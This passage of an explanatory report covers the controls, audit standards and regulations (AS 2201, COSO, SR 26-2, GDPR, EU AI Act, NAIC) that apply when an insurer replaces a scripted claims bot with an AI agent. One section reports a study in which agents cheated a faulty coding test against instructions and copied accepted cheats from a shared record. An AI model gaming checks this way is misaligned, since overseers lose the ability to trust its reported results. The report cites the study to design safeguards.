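Suppose the insurer's agent gets 100 of 10,000 claims wrong, and handlers review the 1,000 claims with the lowest confidence. Picking 1,000 claims at random would catch about ten of the errors. If the scores for right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width, reviewing the lowest-confidence claims would catch about 13 errors at a discrimination of 0.54 and about 37 at 0.75, the level of the best agent on the tracker. Even with that agent, about 63 wrong claims would go through, and the review would take about 83 hours at five minutes a claim.

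Training might improve calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models are often well calibrated after their initial training on text, and that the later training that makes them useful as assistants can damage their calibration. An insurer that rents a model can't fix that, but it can test whether the scores help by checking how many of the agent's wrong answers have low scores. For this it needs past exceptions with known answers, including a few dozen that the agent gets wrong.

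Until a test like that succeeds, the insurer should refer claims based on facts that ordinary code can check, such as whether a search returned two customers or a match was made by name instead of policy number. A low confidence score can be one more reason to refer a claim, but a high one shouldn't exempt a claim from review. Some of the random sample should come from the claims on which the agent was most confident, because nobody will otherwise review those.

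### Failures that agents share

The insurer could add a second agent to check the first. If the first agent gets 100 claims wrong a month and the second independently misses 1% of errors, about one wrong claim a month gets through. But the two may make the same mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate error rates underestimates how many errors get through. If the second agent misread half of the invoices that the first misread, about 50 wrong claims would get through each month. A reviewer built on a different model, or a check in ordinary code, is less likely to repeat the first agent's mistakes.

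Agents can also copy bad behavior from one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault.

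Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat.

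A single sentence in the instructions could also start the cheating. Of 68 lone agents told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left that sentence out and whose shared record was still empty, 4 cheated. The model made a large difference too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

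All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, so the figures are weak evidence of how often cheating would start in an insurer's claims department. It could still spread there in the same way, because firms often give agents past cases as examples. If one agent gets a claim through by entering the repair date as the day the policy began, and the claim is marked as paid, later agents may treat that as an accepted method.

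Given the experimental results, the insurer should remove bad examples from anything its agents can read, because labelling them as rejected isn't enough. It should also start each claim in a new session. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

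## Rules on a financial firm's books, controls and models

Even an insurer that knows how often its agent fails has to satisfy its auditor and regulators under rules that mostly predate agents. Which rules apply depends on the kind of firm and where it operates. Suppose the windscreen insurer's shares trade in the United States, so American financial reporting rules cover its claims payments. Banks and brokers also have to follow rules or guidance on models and records, and EU law covers financial firms' technology suppliers. Separately, the EU AI Act, the GDPR and insurance rules protect the customers whose claims the agent handles.

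### What the auditor looks for

US securities law requires listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate internal accounting controls. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, management must assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these auditors, and its standard *AS 2201* covers their audits of these controls. The standard applies only to auditors, but an insurer that can't supply the evidence its auditor needs won't get a clean opinion.

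The auditor looks for material weaknesses, meaning flaws that leave a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed. A company with even one material weakness can't call its controls effective, even if no error has occurred.

Many of an agent's mistakes won't matter to this auditor. The insurer pays about $77 million a year in windscreen claims, at an average of $640 each, so an agent that got 1% of them wrong would affect about $770,000. The auditor of a large insurer may decide that this is too little to test. If the agent charges a claim to the wrong J. Smith, the mistake harms a customer, but the garage still gets the right amount and the total cost of claims is still correct.

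### Why one test can be enough for a bot

Suppose the insurer is small enough for windscreen claims to matter, and the auditor wants to know whether large payments go to a handler. If a bot applies the $1,000 limit, the auditor can use benchmarking under AS 2201 (paragraphs B28 to B33). The standard describes fully automated controls as "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". An auditor who tested such a control last year may therefore rely on that test again if the firm's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work and the auditor verifies that the control itself hasn't changed.

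Those paragraphs don't say that one test is enough in the first place. Auditors conventionally test a single example of each kind of transaction, based on similar reasoning. For the windscreen bot, the argument goes like this.

1. The auditor submits a $1,001 invoice, and the bot refers it to a handler. Because the bot is deterministic, it would do the same with that invoice every time.
2. Every invoice over $1,000 reaches the same line of code, so this one stands for all the others.
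3. The firm's change records show that nobody has altered the script since the test, so the result still holds in December and perhaps next year.

The argument has limits even for a bot. AS 2201 warns that an automated control may depend on tables and settings outside the program, such as the rate table used to calculate interest. It also tells auditors to retest after a while, because business conditions can change. For example, a control written only for positive amounts stops working once someone posts a credit.

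### Why the same argument fails for an agent

If the $1,000 limit is only a sentence in an agent's instruction, each step of the argument breaks down.

1. The agent may treat the same invoice differently next time, so passing a single test proves little.
2. Large invoices don't all pass through one line of code. The agent might respect the limit on a plain invoice and overlook it when a garage bills the glass and the fitting as two separate totals. AS 2201 tells auditors to consider how far they can match a control to a defined program before they use benchmarking, and here there is no such program.
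3. An unchanged instruction doesn't show that the control is unchanged. The standard regards purchased software as especially suitable for benchmarking when the vendor doesn't let customers modify it. Customers can't modify a hosted model either, but the vendor can, and they may not notice.

The second failure is the hardest to repair. Suppose the insurer ran an open model on its own machines with batch-invariant kernels, so that the same prompt always gave the same output. The test would then be repeatable, and the insurer could prove that the model's files hadn't changed. But the next invoice is a different prompt, and a correct answer for $1,001 from one garage doesn't guarantee a correct answer for $1,450 from another. A single test is enough only if the control gives repeatable results and handles all cases of the same kind alike.

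AS 2201 as a whole weighs against the argument that an agent can't suffer a human breakdown because it isn't human, though its wording leaves room for that reading. The standard treats automated controls as lower risk if the general controls over technology are effective, but it also lists a control's complexity and the importance of the judgments in it as reasons to demand more evidence. An agent is automated but, like a clerk, exercises judgment. The standard also requires the auditor to check that "the person performing the control" has the necessary authority and competence, and it doesn't explain what that would mean for a model.

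### Testing the agent by sampling

AS 2201 sets no sample sizes, but it requires more evidence for riskier controls. For a control that clerks carry out many times a day, auditors usually check a sample of cases from across the period. The same method would work for the agent.

1. Sample only from claims over $1,000. If 200 of the 10,000 monthly claims are that large, a random sample of 59 from all the claims would contain about one of them.
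2. Record which model, instruction and tools handled each claim, and start a new sample when any of them changes.
3. Check 59 large claims. If the agent referred all of them to a handler, the auditor can be 95% confident that it overlooks the limit less than 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the clean sample of 300. A test plan that tolerates one missed claim needs a sample of 93.
4. Compare the invoice with the outcome, by hand or with separate code, instead of rerunning the agent.
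5. If the sample dates from September, gather more evidence before the year ends.

Five percent is a loose standard for the insurer, since it would allow ten large payments a month without approval. The auditor can accept it if other controls, such as a monthly review of large payments, would catch unapproved payments that add up to a serious amount. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective without working every time, but clean accounts don't prove that it works, so the auditor has to test it directly.

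The auditor's opinion on controls applies to the last day of the financial year, and a new control has to run long enough before then for the auditor to test it. An insurer that switches models in mid-December might leave too little time. If it switches in June, the auditor needs to test only the new version for that opinion, but has to test both versions if they also rely on the control to reduce other work on the accounts.

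If the model provider's service forms part of the insurer's information system, the auditor also has to consider the provider's controls. Under AS 2201, a report by the provider's own auditor is evidence that those controls work only if it includes tests of how they operated. A report on the security of the provider's servers wouldn't show whether the model stays within the $1,000 limit. The auditor can also test the insurer's own checks on the provider's output, which is probably more practical.

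The cheapest solution is a fixed check in the payment tool, which the auditor can go back to testing once. The check makes the sentence in the agent's instruction redundant, and AS 2201 doesn't generally require auditors to test redundant controls. Code can't as easily guarantee that the agent reads the invoice correctly, so the auditor may still need to test a sample.

### Guidance on generative AI from 2026

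The PCAOB hasn't written a standard for AI. Its latest amendments on technology cover general analysis tools that auditors use and explicitly exclude AI, according to CalCPA, the association of California accountants. The amendments also stress controls over information technology and apply to financial years that began on or after December 15, 2025 (Federal Register, 2024). Auditors, investors and lawmakers have since pressed the board to address AI, as Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* reported in May 2026. AS 2201 will change on December 15, 2026, but its benchmarking paragraphs will stay the same.

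The most detailed guidance comes from COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations. American companies have to assess their controls against a recognised framework, and most use COSO's. Its earlier guidance on RPA dealt with bots that follow fixed rules. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett and colleagues, 2026), which COSO published in February, applies the same framework to systems whose output varies. Emett and colleagues advise firms to treat that output as claims to validate, and to ask first whether a deterministic tool would do the job more reliably.

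They also define a firm as relying on AI for financial reporting when management depends on the AI's output as part of the evidence that a control works. In their example, AI matches accounting entries to documents, and a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's output. If the person responsible repeats the matching on all or a sample of the entries and documents the review, the firm isn't relying on the AI and can keep less evidence.

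A handler who approves the windscreen agent's suggestion after reading only its stated reason would therefore be relying on the agent. The insurer would then need to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it sampled cases and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. Handlers can avoid this reliance by opening the invoice and finding the policy independently, but that takes five minutes a claim. As a compromise, they could repeat the search on 60 of the 300 monthly exceptions and spend one minute on each of the others, which would take nine hours a month instead of 25.

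Under the guidance, a firm should control an agent's prompts as it controls other system settings, with approvals, version history and a way to restore the old version. The person who can change the settings shouldn't also approve the output. If a claims manager rewrites the sentence about the $1,000 limit in the prompt, somebody else should approve the edit, as they would for a change to the bot's script.

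Emett and colleagues give the example of an agent that reconciles accounts and posts an entry automatically when its confidence passes a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. On Princeton's tracker, agents' confidence scores were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, so an insurer would have to prove that its threshold works before using an agent this way. Emett and colleagues also suggest comparing the outputs of independent models, but this misses errors that the models share.

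They also expect the definition of a control failure to change. Instead of one pass-or-fail measure, a firm might set acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage and other properties. AS 2201 already tolerates some deviations, so this is a smaller change from existing practice than it sounds. The ranges are hard to choose, and the guidance gives no figures for how many wrong postings are acceptable.

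In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants, advised auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its reporting, including indirectly through other departments. It also advised them to consider how AI differs from standard automation when they assess risk (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The AICPA still plans to add detailed guidance on judging audit evidence from companies that use AI, which would help most with the sampling question.

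### Model risk guidance for banks

Banks have separate guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from decisions based on a faulty or misused model. The main American text was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 until April 17, 2026, when three federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

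The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes deterministic software with no such theory behind it, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers neither a bank's scripted bot nor the agent that replaces it, but it still covers any conventional fraud-scoring model the agent consults.

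The footnote adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. American Banker complained that this leaves banks to decide for themselves how to handle agents. KPMG (2026) noted that the regulators plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including agents.

Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 isn't binding, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that puts an error-prone agent in charge of payments could therefore face regulatory action without breaking any rule about models.

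Some of the guidance in SR 26-2 would suit agents anyway. It advises validating a model before first use and having independent experts challenge it. It also recommends looking at risks across several models that share data or assumptions, which would apply to a bank whose agents all run on the same language model. Its advice to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes is harder to apply to agents. If an agent matches an exception to the wrong customer, nobody may ever find out, so the bank would need people to check a sample.

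British and Canadian regulators define models more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, put its statement SS1/23 into effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The statement's definition of a model allows qualitative output, so it could include an agent that returns a decision in words. The statement also asks banks to consider applying parts of the framework to complex rule-based systems that affect important decisions, which could include some bots. It contains expectations, not rules, and has no section on agents.

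Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on May 1, 2027. It covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes AI methods. A Canadian version of the windscreen insurer should expect to list its agent as a model, rate its risk and validate it. A model's autonomy is one factor in the rating, so an agent that pays claims should get more scrutiny than one that suggests a policy. E-23 is also guidance, but supervisors will use it when they examine firms.

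In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. A firm there should check for a final version before relying on the proposal.

### Supervision and records at brokerage firms

American brokers must follow rules on supervision and recordkeeping. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a reasonably designed supervisory system, and FINRA considers its rules "technologically neutral", so they apply to an agent as they do to any other tool. A broker is still responsible if an agent makes a bad trade or sends a misleading email.

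FINRA discussed the risks of agents for the first time in its oversight report for 2026, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). On January 27, 2026, it published observations on how member firms use agents. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) lists agents acting beyond their intended scope and authority among FINRA's concerns. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that the observations create no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones.

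Rule 3110 also requires a firm to have a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) review its securities transactions and to keep written evidence of the review. Suppose a broker's bot enters customer orders from a form, and the firm replaces it with an agent that reads orders from emails. A supervisor who used to check a few orders and the bot's change log now has to look for misread emails, which could affect any order. A review procedure that was reasonable for the bot may therefore not be reasonable for the agent.

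According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), FINRA's report suggests that firms using an agent to do the reviewing could consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in their procedures. DLA Piper also reads the report as a warning against overreliance on automation, and infers that FINRA expects some human oversight or adjusted quality testing.

The SEC's Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 specify which records brokers must make and how long they must keep them, usually three or six years. The records include orders, ledgers and business communications. An email to a customer about an order is a business communication even if an agent wrote it. Neither rule lists an agent's prompts or tool calls, so firms have to judge whether a particular log falls into an existing category. FINRA advises firms to consider storing prompts and outputs, but this doesn't establish whether the SEC's rules cover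 them. Keeping the whole log for the required period is safer, but it means storing more customer data.

The SEC lets brokers store electronic records either in a format that nobody can overwrite or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail from which the firm can re-create the original if someone changes or deletes it. Under the second option, the firm must be able to recover the record of an order, but it doesn't have to make the agent reach the same decision again.

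### Outside technology suppliers in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 17, 2025. It covers technology failures, including failures of technology that firms buy from others. Under DORA, a European insurer that rents a model over the internet would be using an outside technology service, and the insurer would remain fully responsible for complying with financial rules.

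The insurer must list its contracts with such suppliers in a register and include certain terms in each contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract also needs precise performance targets, rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition period if the insurer leaves. Whether windscreen claims count as critical depends on how badly a failure would damage the insurer's business. A small insurer that sells mostly motor cover might well decide that they are critical.

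A bot can raise the same questions if it runs on a vendor's cloud service, but a script on the insurer's own servers can usually keep running while the insurer looks for another vendor. If the insurer rents an agent and loses the provider, it loses the part that makes the decisions. It can move its instructions and tools to another model, but it has to repeat its tests because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. An exit plan should therefore name a second model and include test results for it.

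DORA also requires firms to record, test and approve changes to their technology systems. When a provider changes a rented model, the contract can require notice, and the insurer can run the same set of old claims through the model every week to look for unannounced changes. DORA sets no accuracy standard for a model's decisions, so the insurer has to negotiate any such target itself.

In November 2025, EU supervisors named the first suppliers that they considered critical to the financial system and would oversee directly. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many firms rent models. This oversight doesn't replace the insurer's own checks.

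### Whether any rule requires identical outputs

These rules require accurate records, working controls and evidence of both, but none of them requires an automated process to give the same output every time.

| Area | Binding | Guidance | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US financial reporting | Securities law for companies, AS 2201 for auditors | COSO and AICPA, both 2026 | Whether an agent can ever count as an automated control for benchmarking |
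| US banks | Law on unsafe or unsound practice | SR 26-2, which excludes agents | How to validate an agent |
| UK and Canadian firms | General duties to manage risk | SS1/23, and E-23 from May 2027 | How to validate a process whose steps vary |
| US brokers | Rule 3110, SEC record rules | FINRA's 2026 report and observations | Whether tool calls are required records |
| EU suppliers | DORA | Supervisors' explanations of DORA | How accurate a rented model must be |

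Repeatability is still useful in practice under these rules because it spares a firm the repeated sampling. Sampling might add little work for one limit on one kind of claim, but a large company can have hundreds of automated controls.

A firm can also hold itself to a stricter requirement by how it words its own controls. Under AS 2201, the auditor tests whether a control operates as designed, and the design is whatever the insurer has written down. If the insurer wrote that "the system refers every claim over $1,000", each such claim that the agent pays by mistake is a deviation. When the insurer replaces the bot, it should rewrite the control document to name the component that enforces the limit and the person who reviews any claims that get past it.

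## Rules on credit and insurance decisions about customers

A claim charged to the wrong customer matters to that customer, even if it may not concern an auditor. Separate rules protect people when a firm decides on their loan, premium or claim. Most of these rules apply whether a clerk, a bot or an agent makes the decision, so replacing a bot with an agent creates few new duties. However, it can make existing duties harder to meet, especially the duty to give the true reason for a refusal.

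### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a refusal notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them within 60 days.

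The reasons a lender gives must include the principal ones. It can't simply cite its internal policy or a failing credit score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered.

Suppose a lender's scripted bot refuses any application where debt payments exceed 40% of income. The developer can attach the reason "debt payments too high for income" to that branch of the script, and the refusal letter will be right whenever the figures are. An agent that reads bank statements and then decides has no such branch to attach a reason to. It can write a fluent reason, but Mayne and colleagues found that such explanations are sometimes misleading. A lender that copies the agent's reason into its letters may give some applicants a false reason.

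In a September 2023 circular on complex models, the CFPB told lenders not to pick a reason from its sample form if that reason doesn't reflect the real one (CFPB, 2023). For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule. The circular is guidance, which the agency can withdraw, but the duty to give specific and principal reasons comes from the regulation.

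This year's changes to Regulation B, which took effect on July 21, 2026, left that duty in place. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three main changes, none of them to notices. The most important removes disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others. State law can still apply that theory. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender that stemmed partly from the lender's AI models.

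A lender can still use an agent to collect the figures. The agent might find the applicant's salary in a bank statement, and ordinary code then applies the 40% rule and selects the reason for any refusal. If the agent misreads the salary, that reason will be false, so the lender should ask the applicant to confirm the figures before refusing the application.

Insurers have a narrower duty when they set premiums. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an insurer that charges someone more because of a consumer report must tell them, name the agency that supplied the report, and explain their right to a free copy and to dispute errors. A scripted bot opens the same reports for every customer. If an agent can choose whether to open a report, the insurer should have ordinary code check the log and flag each case in which the agent opened one.

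### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 25, 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

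Article 22 of the GDPR applies to scripted bots as well as agents. The law gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application, which lenders were doing with ordinary code long before language models.

The EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 on December 7, 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Adding a final human reviewer who nearly always follows the machine therefore doesn't take a process outside Article 22.

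A second ruling, on February 27, 2025, dealt with the explanation a customer is owed. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending the algorithm would not. If the firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

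The lender can find out how different data would have changed a bot's decision by editing one figure and rerunning the script. If it uses an agent, it has to run both the original and edited applications many times, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their code example. It might find that the agent refuses an applicant earning €2,000 a month in 29 of 30 runs, and the same applicant earning €2,400 in 4 of 30. The lender can then truthfully report that a higher salary would probably have changed the outcome, but neither ruling settles whether "probably" is enough.

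The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act does not class loans to companies, motor insurance or claims handling as high-risk.

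The Act normally doesn't cover a scripted bot, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A lender that replaces a scripted credit rule with an agent therefore brings the process under the Act. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, which might cover a model that only copies a salary from a payslip. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate them.

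These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, postponed them to December 2, 2027. National Law Review (2026) confirms that the postponement covers credit assessment. A system already in service on that date will have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that launches a credit agent in November 2027 and switches to a new model a year later will have to judge whether the switch counts as a significant design change.

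From December 2027, a lender or life insurer with a high-risk system will have these main duties, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in the amended text of the Act:

- The system must log events automatically, and the firm must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Financial firms keep them with the records that financial law already requires.
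- The system's design must allow people to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. It must also help them resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
- The firm must give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- The firm must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them.

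Lenders should normally keep logs of an agent's tool calls for longer than six months, because a customer refused credit in November might not complain until the following June.

Article 86 adds a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amendments kept that article's start date but postponed the classification of high-risk systems on which it depends, so it probably has little effect before December 2027. For fully automated decisions, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling already gives applicants a similar right.

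Any firm in the EU that uses an agent, including a motor insurer, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### What insurance supervisors expect

American states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model texts for states to adopt. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI on December 4, 2023, and 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by May 1, 2026 (NAIC, 2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance.

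The bulletin explains how existing insurance law, including the laws on unfair claims handling, applies to AI. It is not itself a law or regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* points out. Insurers should have a written programme for governing AI at every stage from product design to claims payment. Controls should be stronger where a decision could do more harm, has less human involvement, or is harder for the insurer to explain.

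Since March 2026, twelve states have been testing a questionnaire that examiners can use to check this. The NAIC first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement during the summer. According to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026), its four parts cover how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs AI, its high-risk systems, and the data behind its models. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reports that examiners also want change histories and evidence that the insurer can audit and explain an outcome. Regulators planned to adopt the final version at their autumn meeting.

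An insurer can't avoid the questionnaire by limiting its agent to suggestions. A life insurers' trade group asked the regulators to exclude algorithms that don't make decisions by themselves. The regulators refused because such systems still influence people's decisions, according to minutes published by NAIC (2026). The questionnaire therefore covers the agent on the windscreen exception queue.

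Colorado has gone further with a 2021 law that prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Such data includes credit scores, purchasing habits and social media activity. A regulation on how insurers govern their use of this data and these algorithms took effect for life insurers in November 2023. Amendments extended it to private motor and health insurers on October 15, 2025.

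The windscreen agent uses only invoices and policy records, so it should fall outside the regulation. If the insurer gave it a web search tool, the agent might look up a customer online without anyone noticing. A scripted bot can't start using a new kind of data unless someone changes its script, so the insurer has to control the agent's list of tools as strictly as it would control changes to a script.

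The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance and risk management on August 6, 2025. It covers AI that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, so it would apply to windscreen claims. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and creates no new duties. It interprets existing insurance law as requiring fair treatment, good data, records, explanations suited to the recipient, and human oversight, all in proportion to the risk. Where an insurer can't fully explain a model, it can compensate with other measures, such as tighter limits on what the model does. Two years after publication, EIOPA plans to review how supervisors have applied the opinion.

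### Deadlines and reasons for claims

Claims-handling law is older and more precise than any of this. Most American states have a law against unfair claims practices based on an NAIC model, which requires insurers to handle claims promptly and to explain refusals. In California, the regulations set these limits:

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the claim | 15 calendar days |
| Accept or refuse it after receiving proof | 40 calendar days, with written notice if the insurer needs longer |
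| Pay after accepting it | 30 calendar days |

An insurer that refuses all or part of a claim must do so in writing and give every reason, including the policy terms behind the refusal. The claim file must let an examiner reconstruct what happened and when, and the insurer must keep it for the current year and the four years before. The insurer should therefore keep the agent's log for as long as the claim file.

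### Testing the windscreen claim

The bot's script pays claims and refers large ones. Suppose the insurer also lets the bot refuse a claim when the policy doesn't cover glass. Here is how the main duties apply to the bot and to an agent that replaces it.

| Duty | Bot | Agent | Part of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the deadlines | Yes, except in the exception queue | Probably, but a run can end without a decision | Whole claim |
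| Give the true reason | Yes, if the data are right | In doubt | Refusal or part payment |
| Treat similar claims alike | Yes, even if the rule is unfair | In doubt | Decision |
| Let the customer reach a person | Only if the insurer arranges it | Only if the insurer arranges it | Refusal or part payment |
| Keep a usable file | Log and script together | Only with a full record of tool calls | Whole claim |
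| Use accurate personal data | Until an invoice layout changes | Until the model misreads something | Reading the invoice |

The bot meets the duty to give reasons because a single line of code refuses the claim, so the insurer can write the matching letter, including the policy clause, in advance. An agent could meet it equally well if it had to choose from a fixed list of reasons and ordinary code checked its choice against the policy system. For example, if the agent chose "no glass cover" but the policy record showed glass cover, the code would block the refusal.

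Similar treatment of similar customers is harder to restore, because an agent can be swayed by comments on a customer's file that the scripted bot never reads. The simplest remedy is to hide free-text notes from the agent, since a windscreen claim doesn't depend on them.

Most of these duties matter only when the insurer refuses a claim or pays only part of it. A customer whose garage receives the full $640 needs no letter of reasons and is unlikely to contest the decision. The duties on reasons and human intervention also don't apply to reading the invoice, because copying a total is not a decision about the customer. The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that evaluated a person, and a court would probably not extend it to a model that only transcribes figures.

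Even so, a reading error can lead to an unlawful refusal. Suppose a policy ended on November 15 and the garage replaced the windscreen on November 13, but the model misreads the replacement date as November 18. The script correctly applies its rule and refuses the claim because the policy had expired, so the customer receives a precise but false reason. A person should therefore compare the invoice with the policy before any refusal goes out. If the insurer refuses 2% of claims, or 200 a month, that means about ten checks per working day, which take 50 minutes at five minutes each.

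### Whether a person approving hundreds of proposals counts

An insurer might prefer to have an agent handle every claim and a person approve each proposal. With 10,000 claims a month and 20 working days, that means 500 approvals a day. One handler working seven hours without a break would have 50 seconds for each. A proper check takes five minutes, so the insurer would need about six handlers.

None of these rules sets a minimum review time per case. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities on Article 22 require human review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to Uber, which had removed drivers from its platform after software flagged them for fraud. The court found that the human review was little more than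 symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

Insurers' use of software to refuse payment predates language models. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. The software behind the refusals compared each test with a list of approved diagnoses, which a simple script can do. California has since barred health plans from letting AI refuse care as medically unnecessary. Only a physician or other qualified professional may do so.

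Regulators are starting to want evidence that people really review automated results. The minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) record an August presentation by Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances. Imsirovic's test was whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question a result. Imsirovic also said an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. Insurers' most common answer was that "a human is in the loop", but they mostly said so in conversation, with little documentation. The presentation didn't change AM Best's rating criteria, and Imsirovic noted that most insurers' agents were still in early pilots.

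Fast approval can arguably be meaningful. What the handler has to check in each case matters more than the number of approvals a day. Ten seconds may be enough if the screen shows the invoice beside the policy record and the handler only has to confirm that two number plates match. It isn't enough to judge whether a second policy covers the repair, or whether the agent overlooked another J. Smith.

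How often handlers overrule the agent gives some indication of whether they are catching its errors. If the agent gets 1% of claims wrong, 500 approvals a day should include about five errors, or 25 in a five-day week. A handler who corrects one a week is missing nearly all of them. But the insurer doesn't know the agent's true error rate, so few corrections could also mean that the agent makes few errors.

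The insurer could resolve this by adding 59 proposals with known mistakes each month, such as a wrong policy or a false reason for refusal, and having the payment tool block any that a handler approves. If handlers catch all 59, the insurer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of errors like these. If they catch 20, about two-thirds of such errors are getting through, and the insurer can no longer claim that its review works.

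The insurer would do better to drop the 500 approvals for routine payments. It can use fixed checks and a random sample for claims that it pays in full, which leaves handlers time for the ten refusals a day, where customers' rights depend on a person's judgment.

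## Putting fixed checks around an agent

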